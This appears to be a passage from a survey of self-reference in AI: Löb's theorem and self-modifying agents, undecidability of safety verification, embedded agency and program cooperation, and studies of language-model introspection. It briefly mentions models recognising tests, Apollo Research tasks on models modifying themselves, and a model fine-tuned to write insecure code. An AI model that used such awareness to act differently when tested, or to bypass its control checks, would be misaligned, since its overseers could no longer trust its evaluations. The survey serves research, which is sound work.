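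When a machine relies on probabilities, small doubts add up over many rewrites. If each of 100 rewrites has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them go well is about 37%. A machine that will rewrite itself many times therefore needs to be far more than 99% sure each time. Proof was attractive because it seemed to avoid this buildup of risk.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the agent's principles of knowledge and belief instead. Its agents don't always know whether they know something, and their beliefs mainly have to be consistent with each other. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. This logic is reasonable for an agent that acts on evidence, although it again gives up some of the introspection that an agent needs to notice gaps in its knowledge. It doesn't help the controller, whose rule is about proofs in T. Facts (a)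 to (c) follow from how proofs work, so a designer can't drop one of them and keep the same notion of proof.

The opposite policy, trusting one's own checks, has a further risk. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) considers a system that announces a claim if it can prove that endorsing the claim would make it true. An adversary could construct a risky claim that meets this condition, and the system would have to endorse it. The endorsement would make the claim true, but the adversary would have chosen which self-fulfilling claim came true.

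A designer might also prevent the machine from changing part of itself. In a comment on Abram Demski's post *seeking collaborators*, a reader asks how much the obstacle matters if we accept a fixed "meta level" in the learning algorithm, since the rest of the system can still become very powerful. Lenat did something similar when he protected a small amount of EURISKO's code from its own heuristics. With this design, the machine never has to approve a new version of the protected part, but any weakness in that part is permanent.

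### Do the paradoxes matter in practice?

Nobody had built an agent that got stuck because of Löb's theorem, but Bolander thought the paradoxes of self-reference had already had a practical effect. In MIRI's 2014 interview *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, he said researchers had moved to logics in which the paradoxes can't arise. He had made the same move himself. In his thesis, more than ten years earlier, he had restricted the axioms of a knowledge predicate, but he now preferred modal operators, partly because they require less computation.

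Bolander thought it was much harder to say whether agents need self-referential sentences, but he suspected that computational agents could do without them. With operators, an agent can have knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on, each on its own level. People seem to work in a similar way. Children begin to master statements about what someone knows about someone else's knowledge at around four, and the next level at seven or eight. Adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level, which is too few for some puzzles but enough for a great deal of social reasoning. As far as he knew, self-reflective agents of the type he had studied were still not in practical use. The closest example he could name was a robot bartender whose planner used a heavily restricted logic of knowledge.

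This is a good argument about everyday introspection, but it's weaker against the Löbian obstacle, which doesn't depend on a designer's choice between predicates and operators. Any theory with enough arithmetic can describe its own proofs, and a machine that proves things about programs needs that much arithmetic. Nearly all designers avoid the obstacle by not requiring proof, so it has so far mattered only to people who want a guarantee that holds through many generations of self-modification.

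### Does undecidability rule out verification?

Some authors have used the same mathematics to argue, much more broadly, that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that we can't in general ensure control over intelligent systems, because doing so would also let us solve the halting problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) summarises their argument and partly disagrees with it.

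One argument of this type supposes that a checker could decide, for every program, whether it will ever cause harm. For any program M and any input, we can write a new program that simulates M on that input and floods the building when the simulation stops. The new program causes harm exactly if M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no such checker exists.

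This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program, but not one that approves a program when it finds a proof of safety and rejects it otherwise. Such a checker would reject some safe programs, including many of the form just described, but an engineer can choose to build a program that is easy to check instead.

Suppose that opening the tank's inlet valve once adds at most 10% of the tank's volume, and that the new controller's last stage lets the valve open only if the gauge reads below 80%. Then the level after any opening is below 90%, so the tank can't overflow. The planner, the part of the controller that decides when to open the valve, can be as complicated as we like, and we needn't know whether its calculations ever stop. The proof requires only that the gauge is accurate and that the planner can't alter or bypass the last stage.

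The old controller can also carry out this proof. It doesn't have to assume that what the new controller proves is true, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise for this property. The drawback is that the new controller can't open the valve at 85%, even when it has proved that this would be safe.

Rice's theorem is often used to extend the argument from halting to other properties. It states that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Fox concludes that the theorem can't in general settle whether we can decide that a machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. The theorem also doesn't apply to facts about a program's text. In the tank example, anyone can check whether the program ends with a comparison between the gauge and 80%. Schmidhuber had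 already met the same objection to his Gödel machine. He replied that Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events during its life. He added that we usually don't know in advance whether a useful proof exists.

The reply from easily checked programs also has limits. It works for a program that somebody designed with a proof in mind, but a program produced by long trial and error may not have a last stage that anyone can isolate. The reply also requires an exact statement of what the program must not do. "The tank does not overflow" is nearly exact already. Fox sees an obstacle in stating other human desires precisely enough for a machine, though he thinks that having machines learn what people want may be a way forward. He also calls certainty that a system satisfies a desire "a tremendously high bar",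 because it requires a formal proof based on a description of both.

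## Agents that appear in their own models of the world, 2008 to 2026

A machine that plans for the real world has to predict events that include its own actions. Such a machine is an embedded agent, meaning it is part of the world it models. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this causes, starting from an idealised agent that avoids them because it is not part of its world.

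### An agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. In each round, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its environment is unknown, so it considers every program that could be producing its observations. A program's initial weight halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. AIXI drops the programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs. Without the actions, this method of prediction is called Solomonoff induction.

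AIXI interacts with its environment the way a person plays a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter the player's brain, and the player never has to predict their own actions.

AIXI couldn't include itself in its hypotheses, because each hypothesis is a program that a computer could run and AIXI is uncomputable. Its hypotheses therefore leave out every world that contains an equally powerful agent. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) considered this a fundamental flaw.

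Unlike the player, an embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can't store even one complete hypothesis about that world. Events can damage or change the agent. Its choice is also a fact about the world, and since it will take only one action, it is unclear what "the result of taking another action" means.

The most direct remedy is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on a simple environment where the reward, 0 or 1, always equals the agent's latest action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the modified AIXI doesn't reliably learn this rule. The product of the probabilities it assigns to the correct reward in each round shrinks towards zero.

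This is a worst case, because an adversary picks the actions and the agent might never choose them itself. The predictor's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some of its programs never produce another symbol. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 partly fixes the problem, because the predictor then learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. It is an open question whether this also holds for environments that involve chance.

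### Five dollars or ten

Even a very simple world can mislead an agent that reasons about its own choice. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two programs. The world program U outputs 10 if the agent program A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. A spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form

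"If A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y",

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

This seems safe because taking the $5 is never better, but the sentences are about the output of A, the program doing the search. A can refer to its own code by the method of Kleene's recursion theorem. Let P be the sentence "If A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0".

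1. Suppose P is provable. With enough time, A finds the proof.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, A outputs 5.
3. U then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. A doesn't output 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false first part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. A's proof system can carry out steps 1 to 5, so by Löb's theorem P is provable.

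A finds the proof and takes the $5. The proof contains no mistake, and P is true. But "if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0" is true only because A doesn't output 10, and A treats it as a description of what the $10 note is worth. "If A outputs 10, then U outputs 10" is just as easy to prove from U's code. Demski and Garrabrant call the harmful proof spurious. More thinking doesn't correct the error, because A makes the proof's conclusion true by acting on it.

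An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. It finds the expected reward of an action by dividing by the probability that it will take that action, so if it is certain that it won't, it has to divide by zero.

One could change A's rule so that it searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that gives the value of both actions. In this example A would take the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes more complicated, while honest proofs do.

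It is also not enough for the agent to be slightly unsure what it will do. A robot might almost always turn left at a junction, and turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It correctly expects a robot with damaged circuits to do badly, so it predicts that turning right would end badly and keeps turning left, without learning anything about the road on the right.

Demski and Garrabrant consider exploration a more promising fix. The agent occasionally takes an action it wouldn't normally take, for instance with the rule "if you are too sure what you will do, do something else". After enough rounds, it will have taken the $10 note several times and found that it is worth $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the other rounds.

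Exploration needs many similar rounds, so it helps little with a choice that comes up only once. It can also mislead an agent that others can predict. Suppose the agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. A single random theft might pay well, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and may not think it worth punishing. But if the agent concludes that theft pays and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire it.

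People take the $10 without difficulty, even if they are certain beforehand that they will. Someone might think "I'd only take the $5 if I had gone blind", which is a strange prediction but still a reason to take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that there is no satisfactory theory of what an agent should mean by "if I did the other thing", even when it knows everything relevant about its world. They don't expect real machines to get stuck on this particular choice.

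### Cooperation by proof

A proof that makes itself true can also be useful. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so the standard advice is to defect. But two players who follow this advice get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

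In the 1980s, game theorists considered players that are programs and can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. They described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No other program can exploit it, but adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent does the same, neither simulation finishes.

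*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates".

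1. Prov('A') → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if it can prove A.
2. Prov('B') → A, for the same reason.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then so are A and B separately, and by lines 1 and 2 both are true. So Prov('A and B') → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Both programs find a proof and cooperate. The argument doesn't require their code to be the same, so one could be in Python and the other in Lisp. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as every statement provable in arithmetic is true.

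The result depends on what a program does when it finds a proof. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument shows that two such programs defect against each other, even though each sounds more trusting than FairBot. Similarly, in the five-and-ten problem, A takes the worse note because its designer programmed it to take that note when it finds a proof.

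FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates.

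The second proof needs a stronger theory than the first. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove that a sentence has no proof. The old controller had the same difficulty. PrudentBot therefore looks for the second proof in arithmetic plus the axiom that arithmetic is consistent.

FairBot might have to search forever, so no computer can run it as described. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes a version that looks only for proofs of up to k characters and defects if there are none. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none of them gave a correct argument at first. Most expected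 both searches to reach the limit without finding a proof.

The proof fits within the limit because it only has to include the number k, which can be written compactly. A million takes 20 digits in binary, but over a million symbols when written as 0 with a million "successor of" signs in front. Critch assumed a proof system with efficient notation, so the length of the required proof grows much more slowly than k and is less than k characters once k is large enough. The same holds for two different programs with different limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof and allows enough extra length for the opponent's code.

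Neither FairBot would gain a point by defecting, even if the two ran on computers in separate rooms and printed their choices at the same moment, so that neither output could affect the other. Critch's reason is that a program that printed "defect" would not be FairBot. Its opponent would have read different code, found no proof of cooperation and defected too. No program can earn more than 2 points against FairBot, so neither player can gain by submitting something else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium in this sense.

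This answer assumes that each program can read the code the other actually runs, and that the code is simple enough to prove things about, as FairBot's is.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

Proof can't help two programs outguess each other. In the game of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs can't both predict each other perfectly and play to win, because the loser would have foreseen the other's choice and chosen differently. Game theory's solution is for each player to choose at random, with heads and tails equally likely.

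*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how programs can reach such solutions by reasoning about each other. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. An oracle for the halting problem can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that consult that same oracle. A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that consult it because it is allowed to answer some questions at random.

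The oracle takes as input a probability p and a program M, which outputs 0 or 1 and may toss coins and query the oracle.

- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer "yes" or "no", with any probability of each.

Let M be a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. M queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no".

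1. Suppose M outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.5. The oracle must then answer "yes" every time, so M always outputs 0, which contradicts the supposition.
2. Suppose the probability is less than 0.5. The oracle must answer "no" every time, so M always outputs 1, which is again a contradiction.
3. So the probability is exactly 0.5, and the oracle must answer "yes" half the time and "no" half the time.

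M is a program version of the liar sentence, but it has a consistent solution because its probability of outputting 1 can lie between 0 and 1. If M's question used 0.3 instead, M would output 1 in 30% of runs and the oracle would answer "yes" 70% of the time. The oracle still gives definite, correct answers to other questions about M. For example, it always answers "yes" when asked whether the original M outputs 1 with a probability greater than 0.4. But nobody can use the oracle to predict what M will do on a particular run.

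Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single reflective oracle can work for all such programs, and showed how an agent can use it to choose. In the five-and-ten problem, let $10 be worth 1 and $5 be worth 0.5. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. This is more than 0.5, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes the $10. If the notes were worth the same, the probability would be exactly 0.5 and the agent might take either.

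However, this method needs a function that gives the outcome that would follow if each action replaced the agent's own output. The designer, who sees the problem from outside, has to supply this function. The oracle therefore removes the paradoxes of mutual prediction, but not the difficulty that the five-and-ten problem was meant to illustrate.

When several such agents play a game, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the oracle the agents share determines which equilibrium they play. For example, if two cars approach each other on a road with no rule about sides, both keep left under one oracle and right under another.

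### Prices for sentences about prices

A reflective oracle gives agents the right probabilities immediately, whereas logical induction computes its probabilities for mathematical statements gradually, as it works out more of the answers.

The method works like a betting market. Every day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence on a growing list. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence proves true, so a price of $0.70 expresses a 70% probability. The method sets its prices so that no trader who uses an efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices had a pattern of errors that such a program could detect, some trader could exploit it forever.

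For each day, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence equivalent to "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5". If the price were 0.3, the sentence would be true, and anyone who bought a share for 30 cents would get a dollar. The sentence would be false at 0.5 or above, so at 0.7 traders could profit by selling. Over time, the prices of these sentences therefore approach 0.5, though they don't have to equal it. Traders can't exploit the tiny difference because the rules require their orders to change continuously with the price, so none can switch from buying to selling at precisely 0.5.

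*Logical Induction* (2016) also considers sentences about the probabilities its method will assign in the future. The method treats these later probabilities as better informed than its current ones. Even if it now assigns a sentence a low probability, its probability for that sentence, given that it will later assign it more than 95%, is roughly 95% or more.

This is similar to what the old controller needed for its replacement, but with a high probability instead of a proof. The trust has to depend on approximate future prices, though, rather than exact ones. Take the sentence "my future price for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the future price will be exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so its probability given that price must be close to 0. Given only that the future price will be extremely close to 0.5, its probability is about 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical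 Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving the method only limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

So a reasoner that accepts a small margin of error can describe its own beliefs and largely trust its future ones without contradiction. But the guarantees hold only in the long run and don't cover how good the prices are on day 100. They are also only about beliefs, so the controller would still need a theory of how to choose actions based on those beliefs.

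### A grain of truth

Players who learn about each other from experience face a further difficulty. Suppose each player starts with a list of strategies the others might be using, gives each some probability, and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. The method works well if the true strategies are on the list, a condition game theorists call having a grain of truth. But if an opponent learns in the same way, its true strategy depends on its own list, which has to include the first player's strategy, and so on.

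In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked whether any reasonably rich list of strategies also contains the best responses to beliefs about that list. For a long time the answers were mostly negative. The list of all computable strategies, for example, fails because the best response can be uncomputable. AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses for the same reason.

Reflective oracles avoid this circularity because programs that consult the oracle can reason about other programs that consult it. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used them to show that a learning agent's hypotheses can include worlds with other learning agents of equal power. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) noted that this work had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and gave a full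 solution. Their list of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the list.

Wyeth and colleagues proved that players who know the rules of a game and play it repeatedly approach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that eventually no player could gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategies. The result also holds for players who don't know the rules if they choose their actions differently. Each player picks one hypothesis at random, with more probable hypotheses more likely to be picked, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes players occasionally try actions they would otherwise avoid, as exploration does in the five-and-ten problem.

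The players all consult the same oracle, which is a strong assumption. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play, so agents from different designers would first have to agree on which oracle to use.

The oracle also fixes the modified AIXI's failure to learn that its reward equals its action. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies sequences in which every second symbol copies the one before, while the others may follow no computable pattern. Her proof uses a hypothesis that refers to the predictor: "every second symbol copies the one before it, and for all other symbols, the predictor's own forecasts are right". Ordinary Solomonoff induction does not include this hypothesis, because the predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute, but the version with a reflective oracle does.

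The hypothesis and the predictor give identical forecasts for the unpredictable symbols, so neither gains on the other there. The hypothesis is always right about the copied symbols. But no hypothesis on the list can outdo this type of predictor by more than a fixed amount, which depends on the hypothesis's length. If that amount is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct copied symbol a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, and its forecasts for these symbols approach certainty. Kusum extends the argument to rules that only limit the next symbol's probability to a range.

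### Predicting oneself and one's twin

The agents in these results predict their opponents, but they still treat their own choices as separate from everything else they predict. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicts its own future behaviour, so it can pick the best present action without planning all its later moves. Wyeth and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a version whose beliefs about its own behaviour are consistent. But Self-AIXI assumes that its behaviour and its environment are independent, so it learns nothing about other agents from observing its own actions.

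*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions the same way they predict other events. If two agents are copies of the same AI model, or have independently found the same solution to a problem, one agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do.

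Such evidence can change the best choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you. You can expect 2s points if you cooperate and s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s, if you defect. Cooperating is better if s is greater than 0.75, and for an exact copy s is 1. This way of choosing is called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory instead counts only an action's effects. Your choice doesn't cause your copy's choice, so by this standard defecting is worth one extra point even against a copy.

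FairBot has to read its opponent's code to cooperate, whereas these agents need only believe that they are similar enough to the other player. They can therefore cooperate in more situations, but they are easier to exploit. An agent that wrongly believes s is 0.9 will cooperate with a defector and get nothing, at least until it corrects that belief.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents have good reason to expect such similarities. A universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents of the same size, because the description has to include the agent's program only once. A learner that prefers shorter hypotheses, like AIXI, therefore starts out expecting other agents to resemble it to some degree. This is a good argument about what such a learner would believe, but it leaves open whether shorter descriptions are the right guide to how similar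 real agents are.

If the agents' hypotheses include the true universe, their behaviour converges to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs eventually predict correctly what happens, but they may still be wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, because it never observes that. An agent could therefore settle into taking the $5 even though its predictions of what happens are perfectly accurate. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stronger equilibrium, based on the agents' true similarities, but their convergence result is for the subjective one.

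### Which of these agents could run

Some of these results are about programs, while others are about ideal objects that programs can at best approximate. An important category in between is "limit-computable" quantities, for which a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually converges on the right value, though no one can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is an example. To guess whether another program ever stops, a program can run it, answer "never stops" at first, and change the answer to "stops" if it does. The answer changes at most once and the final answer is always right, but while it is "never stops", we don't know whether it is final.

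| Construction | Can a program compute it? |
|---|---|
| AIXI | No, not even in the limit. |
| A version of AIXI that is nearly optimal | In the limit. |
| FairBot with unlimited proofs | No, its search may never end. |
| FairBot with proofs of up to k characters | Yes. |
| A suitably chosen reflective oracle | In the limit. |
| The strategies in the 2025 grain-of-truth results | In the limit. |
| Logical induction | Yes, but its guarantees hold only in the long run. |

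The first two entries are results from *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). Agents with a reflective oracle are easier to approximate than AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a major advantage, since a program could produce better and better approximations for as long as it runs. They also see a serious limitation, which is that these agents still have unlimited computing power. Such an agent has no use for a faster successor, so it is unclear what the theory implies about self-improvement.

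A program marked "Yes" in the table may still be impractical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a FairBot that tried them all would never finish even this short search. Critch proved that cooperation begins at some value of k but didn't calculate that value. The original FairBot can't run at all, but Barasz and colleagues found a procedure for calculating how any two agents of this type would behave towards each other. Two of the researchers wrote a program to check the paper's results.

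Meulemans and colleagues suggest their embedded agents as a theoretical model of language models that act as agents. Such a language model uses the same network to generate its actions and to predict the text it will receive in reply, so in a sense it already predicts itself. But their universal agents are ideal reasoners that rely on a reflective oracle, and their theorems don't establish that a trained network's predictions about itself are accurate.

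## What language models know about themselves, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Nobody gives it a constant for "I", a list of its beliefs or a description of its own code. It still answers questions about itself fluently, and since 2022 researchers have been testing how far these answers depend on what happens inside the model.

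### Where the self-descriptions come from

Much of what language models say about themselves comes from other people's writing. The training text contains descriptions of AI systems and many examples of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can learn to talk as if it introspects without doing so. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) because it learned to in training, without inspecting its own architecture.

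Developers then train the model further, a stage called post-training, to answer as a particular assistant, such as Anthropic's Claude. The assistant has a way of speaking about itself and is given facts such as its name and maker. *As a Language Model* (2026) reports that the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks each speaker's turn, switches a model's self-referential voice, and that researchers can reproduce the switch by changing the model's internal activity.

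A language model's internal activity can affect what it writes about itself. The network processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces an activation, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses and modifies. Layers processing later tokens can use it too, so the state of the network at one word can influence a self-description several sentences later. Smith had to build this kind of causal connection into 3-Lisp. A language model's architecture already allows it, but the model may not learn to use it for self-description during training.

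### Four kinds of self-knowledge

Researchers have tested at least four abilities that they call self-knowledge or self-awareness. In each case, a model could often answer correctly without examining itself.

| Ability | Example question | How a model could answer without examining itself |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about itself | Which company trained you? | Its training text contained the answer. |
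| Knowing its situation | Is this a test? | The prompt resembles published tests. |
| Predicting its own behaviour | Would your answer be an even number? | Most models would give an even number. |
| Reporting an internal state | Has anyone changed your activations? | The wording of the prompt suggests an answer. |

A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. In 2024, the AI testing organisation Apollo Research gave 14 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model showed moderate awareness of its identity as an AI but was weak at reasoning about itself when it had to act. Some tasks required it to notice that it first had to modify itself or a future copy, an ability that matters for models that edit their own code.

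### Introspection or a good guess?

If a model correctly predicts that it would choose the cautious option in some dilemma, the prediction may be based on information about its own tendencies or on a guess that assistants usually choose the cautious option. We can't tell which from the prediction's accuracy.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) examined an experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues had divided sentences about everyday actions into two groups according to a model's activations while it read them. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the group of a new sentence, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it monitored its activations. But for one set of labels, Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier with access only to the input words did at least as well. For another set, they removed the connection between the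 labels and the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label. The model could therefore have been guessing the labels from the sentences rather than from its activations.

Researchers can rule out such guesses in two ways. They can give another model the same information and see whether it does as well, or they can change an internal state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey adds that the change must not reach the report through the model's own output. For example, if researchers alter a model so that it keeps mentioning bread, it may report this after a few sentences, but anyone reading those sentences could do the same.

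Lindsey's last criterion is that the model must represent the state as one of its own. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that word has become likely. If they instead ask whether it notices an unexpected thought, it needs a further step to get from "love" to "yes".

For Singh and colleagues, the crucial requirement for introspection is that a system represent its states as its own. They compare this with reflection in programming languages, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values it uses. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became too large would be accurate, and its output would depend causally on the state it reported, but it would contain no representation of that state as its own. The rule therefore has a very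 simple form of introspection only if causal dependence is enough. Some of the disagreement about language models is about whether to use this standard or also require representation.

### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

A model can usefully predict whether it knows an answer, which the program looking for Mike's telephone number could not do. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models were well calibrated when judging their own answers (reported in Macar, Yang and colleagues, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). When such a model gives answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are. The researchers also trained several models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. But an obscure question is hard for almost any model, so a model could succeed at this task partly by recognising hard questions.

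In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a stricter test. A typical prompt asked a model to continue a list of animals. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model what the second letter of its answer to that prompt would be. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

At first, the models did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on types of prompts left out of this training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

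"Looking Inward" (2024) tested whether models trained to predict their own behaviour were using more than their training examples. It trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared their predictions. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. GPT-4o is the more capable model, so general ability can't explain both results. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35%, still well below Llama's accuracy about itself. For the older GPT-3.5, the advantage in predicting its own behaviour was only 0.8 percentage points.

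The questions used the word "you" even when the correct answers described the other model, so training had connected "you" to a different system. An indexical like "you" refers to the right agent only if something connects it to that agent.

In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had already trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude. This fine-tuning didn't include any questions about the model itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't simply repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

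Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount" might compute "Fuji" in its middle layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

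Self-simulation gives a model information that others lack, but it doesn't require the model to have a description of itself. The factorial program runs its own instructions again without representing them, and a model could predict its own answer in much the same way.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a different objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it might predict itself better even without special access to its own states. They therefore compared models with nearly identical ones. Some of their 21 open models differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

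Song and colleagues took pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", measured which one a model gave a higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. If a model introspects, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. The study found no such advantage, and the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A similar experiment on predicting words, which included nonsense text with no correct continuation, also found no advantage.

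These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues gave their models no training in self-prediction, and without such training Binder's models did poorly too. Training a model very similar to Llama to predict Llama's behavior would be a direct test. If that model did as well as Llama itself, resemblance would explain Llama's advantage in predicting itself.

Later studies also disagree. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces the Introspect-Bench tests and concludes that frontier models, the most capable of their time, have privileged access, without special training, to how they choose their outputs. Song and colleagues had acknowledged that larger commercial models might succeed where theirs failed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that what models say about themselves is generic. Its fine-tuned models became much better at predicting a measure of their own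 tendency to agree (acquiescence), but the training also changed how they behaved. A model can thus make a description of itself out of date by learning it, like Perlis's agent with exactly two beliefs. Researchers therefore have to measure the behaviour again after training, as Binder and colleagues did.

### Tendencies that nobody described to the model

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. According to Song and colleagues, one model learned to write insecure code and could then state "The code I write is insecure".

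Song and colleagues suggest that the original training text may already have linked insecure code with people's admissions of writing dangerous code. Training a model on insecure code could then make it more likely to produce such admissions, without any introspection.

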